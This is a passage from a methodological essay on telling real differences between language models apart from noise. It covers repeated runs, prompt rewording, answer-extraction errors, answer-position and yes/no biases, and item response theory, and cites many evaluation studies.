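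Reading p as the model's confidence would also be a mistake. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely should answer yes every time when forced to choose, so a model that answers yes on 60% of runs isn't necessarily forecasting 60%. Asking the model for a probability is better. The subtraction still works for numerical answers. The average squared gap between a run of A and a run of B, minus the average squared gap between two runs of the same model, equals the squared difference between the two models' mean answers. For items with several possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the models' probabilities of giving each answer.

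### How many runs it takes

Each model needs at least two runs to show whether its answers vary. Two may be enough to estimate the average excess across several hundred items, but they are almost useless for judging a single item.

With n runs of each model, the difference between their shares of yes answers has a standard error of

√( [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n )

If two models answer yes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it takes 48 runs of each before the true difference of 0.2 is twice the standard error. For 0.95 and 0.05, five runs of each are usually enough. But the two-standard-error rule relies on a normal approximation, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this gives inadequate error bars for small samples. With so few runs, it's easy to count the possibilities instead. Suppose five runs of A all give yes and five runs of B all give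 no. If the models were the same, there would be 252 equally likely ways to divide the ten answers between them, and only two of these (0.8%) would produce a perfect split. The chance of a perfect split is 2.9% with four runs each and 10% with three, so three runs of each model can't rule out chance at the usual 5% level. With five runs each, the probability is still below 5% if one answer breaks the pattern (4.8%).

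These figures apply to an item that the evaluator chose in advance. If the evaluator found the item by searching for disagreements, new runs are needed, because items selected this way tend to show less disagreement when rerun (regression to the mean).

Putting the observed shares straight into (p − q)² gives a result that is too high on average. If two identical models each answer yes half the time, their shares over five runs each will usually differ by chance, so the squared difference averages 0.1 instead of 0. Counting disagreements over pairs of runs, without pairing any run with itself, removes this bias. The result for a single item can then be slightly negative, which is harmless in an average over many items.

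### Prediction noise and data noise

The same split between stable differences and chance appears in the statistics of benchmark scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treated an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are a sample from a larger population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, builds on this and separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs. Data noise arises because another, equally good set of questions would have given a different score. The two add up:

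total variance = variance across questions of the expected score + average run-to-run variance on a question

Even if a model never changes its answers, its score has data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and B gets 52, rerunning both on the same questions may always give the same scores. But each score has a standard deviation of about five questions, so a new set of questions could easily reverse the order.

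It helps to give both models the same questions and compare them question by question. The variance of the difference is then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Models tend to find the same questions hard, so their scores have positive covariance, and pairing the scores question by question reduces the noise in the comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the smallest difference an unpaired comparison of two models can detect with one run each is about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

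When answers are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, Wang's paired prediction variance is exactly the average disagreement of a model with itself. The paired data variance is the average excess disagreement minus the square of the gap in overall accuracy. Someone comparing two models' world models is therefore looking for the excess disagreement that someone ranking the models would treat as noise.

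Wang measured prediction noise and data noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so its variance was less than a quarter as large. So when two equally accurate models each answer once and only one is right, less than a fifth of those splits reflect a stable difference. That share may not apply to forecasts or value questions, because all of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, where two different wrong answers count as agreement.

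In Wang's results for CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature made differences that would otherwise come and go between runs look permanent.

### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on ambiguous return policies

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, measured both kinds of disagreement on questions that have no single right answer. They wrote 40 return requests that depend on ambiguous passages in Amazon's return policy, such as the requirement that items be in "unused condition". They combined each request with ten customer personalities to make 400 scenarios. In each scenario, a model acting as the service agent talks to a customer played by GPT-4o mini, then settles the case with a full refund, a denial, escalation to a human or one of a few other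 outcomes.

Borkakoty and colleagues ran each of four models three times on 98 of the scenarios. Two runs of GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome 69.5% of the time, and two runs of GPT-5 did so 34.2% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, agreed in only 21.1% of cases, which was below the average for pairs of models from different companies (26.7%). They conclude that the disagreement is "driven by policy ambiguity rather than cross-lab behavioral divergence".

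The three rates are comparable because they all measure agreement between two runs on the same 98 scenarios. The paper's more prominent figure, that all four models agreed in 4.2% of scenarios, isn't comparable with them because it covers all 400 scenarios and requires four answers to match. For example, a model that chose one outcome 70% of the time and another 30% would agree with itself in 58% of pairs but only 25% of groups of four.

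If ambiguity made every model choose among the defensible outcomes with the same odds, two different models would agree about as often as one model agrees with itself when rerun. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 have an average self-agreement of 51.9% but agreed with each other in only 21.1% of cases, an excess disagreement of about 31 percentage points. The excess would have been 51.9 points if they had never chosen the same outcome. A large part of the split is therefore a stable difference between the models. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 and Qwen, which agreed in 41.7% of cases, gives an excess of about 16 points. The comparison between companies shows only that two models from the same company can behave differently.

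Ambiguity in the policy could still make the difference possible. Perhaps GPT-4.1 settles on one reading of "unused" while GPT-5 wavers between several, and both would follow a clear rule. One could test this by clarifying the policy and seeing whether the excess shrinks. Borkakoty and colleagues clarified it for 80 scenarios and report that the agents' adherence to the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale, but they don't report how often the models agreed.

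The low self-agreement has other causes besides ambiguity. The simulated customer varied from run to run, so two conversations could diverge before the agent made any decision. The subtraction should remove most of this effect, since the customer varied in both kinds of comparison. The researchers also kept 35 of the 40 requests because a model gave different outcomes when they reran them, so the models would probably be more consistent on ordinary returns.

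The choice of outcome labels also affects how consistent a model appears. In a smaller version of the study that used an airline's policies, GPT-5 changed its outcome across three runs in 46 of 100 scenarios, but in 23 after Borkakoty and colleagues merged labels that meant nearly the same thing. GPT-4.1 changed its outcome in 16. The two models chose different outcomes in 47% of scenarios, but the paper doesn't specify whether that figure is from before or after the merging.

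### The unemployment forecasts

In the invented example, model A put the chance of unemployment above 5% at 80% and model B put it at 30%. Suppose the evaluator runs each model ten more times on the original prompt, the averages stay at 80 and 30, and each model's answers have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(5²/10 + 5²/10) ≈ 2.2 points

The gap is more than 22 times as large, so chance does not explain it.

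A standard deviation of 5 points is a plausible assumption. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies and rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They asked three times for each of 6,075 survey responses, and the standard deviation across the three answers averaged 2.2 points. Many of the prompts included the real person's earlier ratings, which probably made the model's answers vary less.

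Forecasts seem to vary more when each run does a fresh search. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe single runs of their forecasting system as unstable and use ten per question as standard. The system's average squared error was 0.1182 for a single forecast and 0.1140 for the mean of ten. If the runs are independent, averaging ten removes nine tenths of the run-to-run variance. That variance is therefore about 0.0042 / 0.9 = 0.0047, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 points. This would raise the standard error of the gap between A and B to 3.1. Even a standard deviation of 20 points would only raise it to 9.

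If the evaluator had known the 5-point standard deviation beforehand, one run of each model would have been enough, because the gap between two single runs would have a standard error of about 7 points. Repeated runs mainly show how much the models vary. They can't detect an effect of the prompt itself, because all ten runs of B used the same wording and format. If that wording pushed B's forecast down by 30 points, it did so in every run.

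## Does the split survive a change of wording, format or answer extraction?

A different prompt might have produced different unemployment forecasts. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators and spacing, and found that the same model's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, but the term covers three different things.

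### Three kinds of prompt sensitivity

Rewording a question sometimes changes a model's answer. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. In their example, a model answers no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", although the two terms mean the same thing.

Sometimes a model gives the same answer in a different form, and the program that extracts the answer makes a mistake. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) asked models to return a diagnosis in a format with labelled fields. In one case, the model gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease under the label "answer", but after a small change to the prompt's vocabulary it gave the same diagnosis under "My answer is". A program that looks for a field called "answer" will miss the second diagnosis.

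Sometimes rewording a question changes its meaning. A careful radiologist who sees a faint shadow might answer no to "Is there a mass?" but yes to the similar question "Could this be a nodule?"

All three could happen to the unemployment forecast. B might move from 30% to 45% because "exceed" became "be higher than". B might also write "there is a 70% chance that the rate stays at or below 5%, so my answer is 30%", and the program might record 70% because it is the first number in the response. Or the new version might ask whether the rate will exceed 5% "in any month of next quarter", which is more likely than a quarterly average above 5% and should get a higher forecast.

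Extraction errors can make two models that agree appear to disagree, because these errors are far more common with some models than with others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a search pattern failed to find an answer in 47.4% of a small Llama 3 model's responses on MMLU-Pro, but in 1.3% of the largest Gemma 3 model's. In *ABCD* (2026), the main extraction rule worked on over 95% of most models' answers but on only 70 to 80% for two DeepSeek models, mostly because of missing spaces. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a program for multilingual mathematics problems that treats every full stop as a decimal point, so it would read a German answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, as 1.

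These errors can also change which model looks better. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but human graders and a language model judge both put Qwen ahead.

### How scoring exaggerates sensitivity

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used 12 templates that kept the questions the same but varied the instructions and details such as whether the options had letters or numbers.

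They then compared two ways of scoring. The first was the method researchers usually use for each benchmark, which is pattern matching for open answers and likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable option as the model's answer, regardless of what the model would write. In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the written response and judged whether it meant the same as the correct answer.

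On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order:

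| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows cover only the four open models, because likelihood scoring needs access to a model's probabilities. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking of these models depended a good deal on the template even with the judge. The last row shows that a good enough program can do as well as a judge. The program for MATH simplifies expressions and checks whether two are mathematically equivalent.

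Other work also finds that scoring matters a lot. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings that an honest evaluator might choose. One Gemma model's score ranged from 31% to 89% depending on the settings. On average, models got 60% of the questions right under every option order, 40% under every prompt format, and 31% under both scoring methods.

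Parupudi also argues that the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard depends on fragile items. On items where neither model's result changed across the 26 settings, five of the 11 neighbouring pairs had identical results and four differed on a single item. But this filter is very strict. For those four pairs, it left 75 to 158 of the 3,679 items, presumably the easiest and the hardest, and two models can tie on those and still differ on the rest.

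Likelihood scoring measures something different from the written answer, and it sometimes gets closer than a judge does to what a model knows. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested two sizes of MedGemma, a medical model from Google. They found that the larger one got 64.5% of questions right under likelihood scoring, more than with any prompt that had it write an answer. They also report that asking MedGemma for reasoning first lowered accuracy by 5.7%, while adding worked examples lowered it by 11.9%.

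### Why later studies still find sensitivity

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, but several studies from 2026 report that it is still a serious problem, especially in medicine. The findings conflict partly because Hua and colleagues looked at averages, while the 2026 studies looked at single items.

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, every template led to the same result, right or wrong. At least one template changed the result on the other 27%, and on GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability, which it is for average accuracy but not for every individual question.

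Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from similar numbers. They put 200 medical questions to 16 small open models and reworded each question in up to ten ways. The models changed their answers on 7 to 17% of the rewordings. For 15 to 37% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct. The 27% from *Flaw or Artifact?* is in the middle of that range.

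Average accuracy can hide such changes because gains and losses cancel. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the order of two people. A second version reworded some of the statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffled the list. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the first version and 72% on the second, but about a third of its 1,800 answers changed in correctness, with 278 going from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right.

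Scoring probably explains little of the medical result. Alkaeed and colleagues read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, a form of likelihood scoring, but the options and layout were identical in every version and only the case description changed. Some of the instability came from compressing the models to save memory. In one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 3% of rewordings at full precision, compared with 7% when compressed, though most models improved less than that.

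The choice of models matters more. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three very different prompts. One was the bare question, one gave a long set of instructions for an expert, and one demanded only the letter of the answer. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku could rule out a difference of more than 2 points, but both got about 98% of the questions right, so their accuracy had little room to vary. The two small models scored around 60%, and for them Ku couldn't rule out a difference of more than 2 points.

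Jiang and Zhai's results are more informative here because they varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the model and task fixed. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions of a problem 79% of the time with no reasoning, 96% with a little and 99% with a lot. Greater difficulty has the opposite effect. With a lot of reasoning, the rate was 67% on a separate set of problems with 2,048 names, although those problems also presented the statements differently.

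Changing a few words can change which of two models scores higher. When the statements used "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 got 93% right and Qwen3.5-27B got 81%. With "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 got 71% and Qwen got 86%. Both models ran without extended reasoning. As a control, Jiang and Zhai also reshuffled the list without rewriting any statements. Rewriting all the statements lowered GPT-5's agreement between versions by 9.7 points more than reshuffling alone did. Chance variation between runs affects both comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

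Other reports of sensitivity to small changes in vocabulary are harder to interpret. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, rewrote each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, then had one model answer them and another grade the answers from 1 to 100. Some of the rewrites added typos or irrelevant background, and others made the instruction vaguer, which changes the question. The grader was also told to give different scores to answers that differed only subtly, and the paper reports no repeats of the same prompt.

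The X-ray study has a milder version of this problem. Replacing a term with a synonym changed the models' answers 6 to 8% of the time, while rephrasings such as "Is there any sign of X?" for "Is there X?" changed them 25 to 35% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan count the second kind of change as pure rewording, but "any sign of" arguably requires less evidence for a yes. They also report that GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 19% and 23% of their answers in one hospital's data, but these figures overstate the usual rate because they come from the 500 questions on which models had changed their answers most.

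### The same model through two interfaces

Elicitation includes the route by which an evaluator reaches a model. Most researchers use an API, an interface for programs, while most of the public uses a chat window. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, sent the same 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant by both routes, with and without web search, three times each. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. The table shows how often two answers to the same question differed:

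| | Two API runs | Two chat runs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 8.9% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| BBQ, search | 12.8% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 4.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| SafetyBench, search | 8.7% | 5.9% | 11.3% |

In every row, answers from different routes differed more often than answers from the same route. In a statistical model of all the pairs, the odds of disagreement were 1.51 times as high between routes as within one (95% interval 1.19 to 1.92). The third column exceeds the average of the first two by about 3 to 4 percentage points.

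That effect is small, but it arose without any change of model or question. Encarnación and colleagues deliberately left each route as the public finds it, including any hidden instructions the company adds to the chat version, so we can't tell which part of the route was responsible. On SafetyBench, the API was 2.6 points more accurate than the chat window without search, but 3.8 points less accurate with it. Someone who reaches model A through an API and model B through a chat window could mistake such differences for differences between the models.

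### How to run a rewording test

The first step is to reword the question enough to test the split without changing what it asks. Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question in ten set ways, such as changing the word order, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, or recasting the question. The model had to keep every number, negation, date and dose, and leave the text unchanged if it couldn't be rewritten safely. A program triggered a new rewrite when two versions were nearly identical.

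Next, someone has to check that each rewording keeps the original meaning. Measures of text similarity are poor at this, since "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" are similar texts with different meanings. A better test is whether each version implies the other. Alkaeed and colleagues kept a rewording only if at least two of three language models trained to recognise implication classified it and the original as implying each other. That left 1,776 of 2,000 rewordings, of which 1,761 remained after review by two larger models and a clinician.

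For the X-ray questions, two versions counted as equivalent only if they would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible X-ray. This rule eliminated 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation. A similar rule for forecasts requires two versions to resolve the same way in every possible future. A negated version, such as "Will the rate stay at or below 5%?", passes if the evaluator subtracts the percentage given from 100. But the rule isn't sufficient, because a version that mentions "a wave of layoffs" resolves the same way while adding evidence.

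Every model should get every version, because models differ in how sensitive they are to such changes. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often models refuse requests about biological research. Changing the framing of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a request) moved refusal rates by 6.7 points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for other companies' models. If the evaluator had used only one framing, the gap between two models would have depended heavily on which framing it was.

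Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, recommend averaging over features that a reported result doesn't mention, such as wording and option order, and reporting results separately for features it does mention. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt and lost by 16.6 points with two. The average of the two settings, a 6.4-point lead for Qwen, hides this reversal. The reversal also depended on format, since Llama's drop disappeared when the examples were given as earlier turns in a conversation.

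Li and Ni also give a formula for how much averaging helps. Reliability here is the share of the variation between items that would reappear with other wordings. If one wording has reliability ρ₁, the average of K wordings has

ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)

In one study, measurements of how difficult each item was for a model had a reliability of at most 0.65 when they used a single combination of wording and option order. Using five combinations would raise that to 0.90, and using twelve would raise it to 0.96. Hua and colleagues similarly found that their 12 templates gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100 did.

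For a single split item, the number depends on how much the gap varies between wordings. Suppose the evaluator puts five versions of the unemployment question to both models, runs each version ten times, and reads the responses to make sure that the program has extracted the right numbers:

| Version | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the rate exceed 5%? (original) | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Will the rate be higher than 5%? | 79 | 32 | 47 |
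| Will the rate stay at or below 5%? (subtracted from 100) | 74 | 36 | 38 |
| Is the rate going to be above 5%? | 81 | 33 | 48 |
| How likely is a rate of more than 5%? | 76 | 34 | 42 |
| Average | 78 | 33 | 45 |

The gap averages 45 points across the five versions, compared with 50 under the original wording. The gaps have a standard deviation of 4.9, which gives a 95% interval of about 39 to 51 for the average. If the standard deviation had been 20, the interval would have been 25 points either way, and halving that would have taken 12 versions. The four new versions alone give a fairer estimate, because the evaluator noticed the split under the original wording, but their average is almost the same, at 44. None of the five versions specifies which unemployment rate is meant. Specifying it would remove an ambiguity, which is a different test from rewording the question.

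### Common prompts and best prompts

The evaluator could also look for the prompt that works best for each model, which often changes how the models compare. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), using the best-performing prompt raised average accuracy by 6% over HELM's standard prompts and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of less than 0.5 between model rankings under default and optimised prompts. Some models gain more than others. On chess puzzles, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found no improvement for GPT-5.6, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had scored higher before optimisation.

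Testing two models on a common set of prompts shows whether they respond differently when people ask the same question in ordinary ways. The evaluator can also use the best prompt for each model and check whether the difference remains. If a split over a diagnosis closes under the best prompts, one model probably had the relevant knowledge but the common prompts failed to bring it out.

Optimising a prompt requires questions with known answers, so it can work for diagnoses and past forecasts but not for conflicts between values. It also pushes both models towards the answer key, which makes them more alike on whatever the key covers. Both models need the same amount of optimisation. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of models that convert text into numbers for search and similar tasks, found that giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults distorted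 the leaderboard.

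## Are the models reacting to a surface cue in the item?

Rewording a question leaves many of its surface features unchanged. When an evaluator rewrites a patient's case, option C keeps its letter, and if it was twice as long as the other options, it still is. One model may choose C because of its letter or length, while another ignores both and chooses a different option. Their disagreement is then no evidence of what either model knows about medicine.

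### How writers' habits gave answers away

Researchers call such cues annotation artifacts when they come from the habits of the people who wrote the items. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which examined two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Both use the same task as Adversarial NLI. To build them, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write three more: one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither.

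The workers took shortcuts. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one contradicted it by writing that she was *not* taking money for them. For "neither", workers often added a purpose (she was selling sticks to provide for her family), and for "follows", they replaced specific words with general ones. Some of this may come from the SNLI instructions, which turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

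Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. It got 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, when it should have done no better than always picking the most common label, which would be right 34 to 35% of the time. They called the items it got right "easy" and the rest "hard", and tested three leading models of the time on both. The best one scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

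They concluded that the models relied heavily on the artifacts. The gap suggests some reliance, but a model that used only the artifacts would have scored close to zero on the hard items, because the cues in those items point to the wrong label. Removing the cues is also difficult. If you delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

Having language models write the items doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on items written by language models and found that the label could still be predicted from the second sentence alone. Classifiers trained on one model's items also did much better on other models' items than on human-written ones, so the models may share some writing patterns.

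### Hiding part of the item

Partial-input tests like this one still find cues in current benchmarks. TruthfulQA asks models to choose between a true answer and a common misconception. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six features, such as its length and its number of negations, and trained a classifier on these alone. Without the questions, the classifier picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation mattered most, and it is a partly legitimate cue because the true answer to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen. In HaluEval QA, a test for made-up answers, the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

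A result like this shows that a cue is available, but not that a particular model uses it. To test for use, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs with the cues flipped, so that the false answers were long, hedged and negative and the true ones were short and positive. They tested classifiers trained on TruthfulQA and built on the internal representations of nine models. The classifiers built on Llama-3.2-3B and BGE-Multi-Gemma2 did about equally well on ordinary new pairs, getting 63% and 64% right. On the flipped pairs, the Llama classifier got only 27% right, while the BGE classifier got 63%. Many of their disagreements on the flipped pairs must therefore come from the cues.

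When two models split on a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can give both of them the options without the question, several times each. If A still mostly picks C, something about the options is attracting it. Models can often find the correct answer this way. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions from the options alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, with both the question and its accompanying image withheld.

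But success without the question isn't always due to a shallow cue. Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote before answering and found that the models often tried to infer the missing question. When a model did this and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. A guess can also come from memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked 14 recent models to reconstruct 2,576 medical questions from their options. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of this was recall and how much was inference from distinctive options.

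The next step is therefore to change the suspected cue and ask the full question again. One of Balepur and colleagues' items asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is equally correct, the model no longer found the answer from the options alone. If A and B disagree on the original item but agree on the version with the stove, they probably disagreed because the engine was the odd one out.

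### Reversing a yes/no question

Yes/no items have no options to hide, but the evaluator can reverse the question so that "yes" means what "no" meant before. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, did this with 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They first removed pairs where the same answer could be correct for both questions, for example because X and Y might be equal. Then they asked each question ten times.

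The researchers flagged a pair of questions if a model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched the model's general lean toward yes or no on similar questions. GPT-4o mini was flagged on 13.5% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. When a model like GPT-4o mini disagrees with one of the other two, its lean toward yes or no is worth checking.

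One of their examples concerns a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no on 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, and on 126 of 200 when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river. In the table, the other answers count as yes, and model B is invented:

| Share of yes answers | Is the salt flat south of the river? | Is the river south of the salt flat? |
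|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 1% |
| Model B | 95% | 5% |

On the first question, the models are 58 points apart. If x is the share of yes answers to a question and y the share to its reverse, then x is the sum of two parts:

content = (x + 1 − y) / 2

lean = (x + y − 1) / 2

A model with no lean to either word has x + y = 1. Gemini has a content score of 68% and a lean of −31 points, while B has a content score of 95% and no lean. So 27 points of the 58-point gap come from content and 31 from Gemini's lean towards no. This split is rough when a share is close to 0 or 100%, because a lean can't push the share much further.

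A model's lean toward one answer can have a reason. When Gemini wrongly answered no, its explanation was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, but its answer to the other version of the question didn't use that standard. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 2,650 pairs of places close to each other in longitude or latitude, and the main findings held for the six models they tried.

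It's easy to misjudge which answer a model is biased towards. In Braun (2025), *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, five models answered questions about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". Braun concludes that in English the models were biased towards "no", whatever it meant. But he compares the number of noes in every version with how often the model chose the second of two options ("void", say) in a neutral version. In the "disagree" version, "no" stands for the first option, so those noes should be compared with how often the model chose the first.

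A consistent model would answer no to exactly one of the two opposite questions about each item, for a total of 3,394 noes. GPT-4o gave 3,453, a very slight lean towards no. The other four models gave between 2,374 and 2,712. Either they leaned towards yes, as people do in surveys, or they sometimes read "disagree" as "agree".

Multiple-choice questions can also be reversed. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) asks a model which options are correct, then which are incorrect, and checks whether the options missing from the second answer are the same ones given in the first.

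For forecasts, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) allows for some noise and flags only deviations too large for noise to explain. In the unemployment example, A's answers to the original question and its negated version add up to 106%, and B's to 94%. A therefore leans 3 points towards yes and B leans 3 points towards no, which explains only 6 points of the 50-point gap between them.

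This test can't catch one kind of cue. Suppose B has learned that questions about exceeding a threshold usually resolve no, and that questions about staying below one usually resolve yes. Its two answers will add up to 100%, even though neither is based on the economy. To detect this, the evaluator can keep the form of the question but change the threshold, asking whether the rate will exceed 3%. The rate is now 4.7%, so the answer should be close to 100%. If B answers 35%, it is reacting to the form.

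Comparing answers at different thresholds can also expose errors that no single answer would. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of two forecasts, a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% and a 50% chance that the same candidate wins by at least 5%, at least one of which must be wrong.

### When splits follow the answer key

With results from many items, an evaluator can look for cues without guessing them in advance. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, did this with the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that predicts whether a test-taker will get an item right. Their version also places models and items on a map:

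log-odds of a right answer = model's overall performance + item's easiness − distance on the map

Items sit close together on the map if they suit the same models. Within a task, neighbours often had just the correct answer in common, whereas one would expect a map of skills to group items that need similar reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that all of an item's nearest neighbours share its answer, yes/no items scored 0.96, true/false items 0.89 and items with lettered options 0.37.

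On Web of Lies, a set of 250 puzzles about who is telling the truth, two models disagreed on every item, apparently because BgGPT always said yes and Hebrew-Gemma always said no. BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer yes right and all 128 with the answer no wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite, so their scores were almost equal (49% and 51%). An evaluator who searched for disagreements would collect all 250 items and learn nothing about how either model reasons.

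The scoring method also affects the grouping. In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, Luo, Jiang and colleagues showed the same lettered options each time and scored the probability of either the option's letter or its text. Items grouped by answer more strongly when they scored the letters, by 0.06 to 0.09 on the same scale. Printing the letters without scoring them did not increase the grouping.

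One can also estimate each model's lean towards each answer and subtract it, but the adjusted results should be treated with caution. On BBH, this adjustment moved one model from 396th place to 814th and another, with nearly the same accuracy, from 344th to 97th. In the test with lettered options, it reduced the correlation with the text-scoring ranking from 0.98 to 0.88. Where possible, it's better to change the format and run the models again.

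### Letter preference and shared randomness

Questions that models get right or wrong together may depend on the same piece of knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for other causes, starting with single models that answered the same questions 30 to 100 times. A model's knowledge doesn't change between passes through a test, so it can't explain why the model would get two questions right on the same passes. When the runs were independent, Ali found no pairing of this kind.

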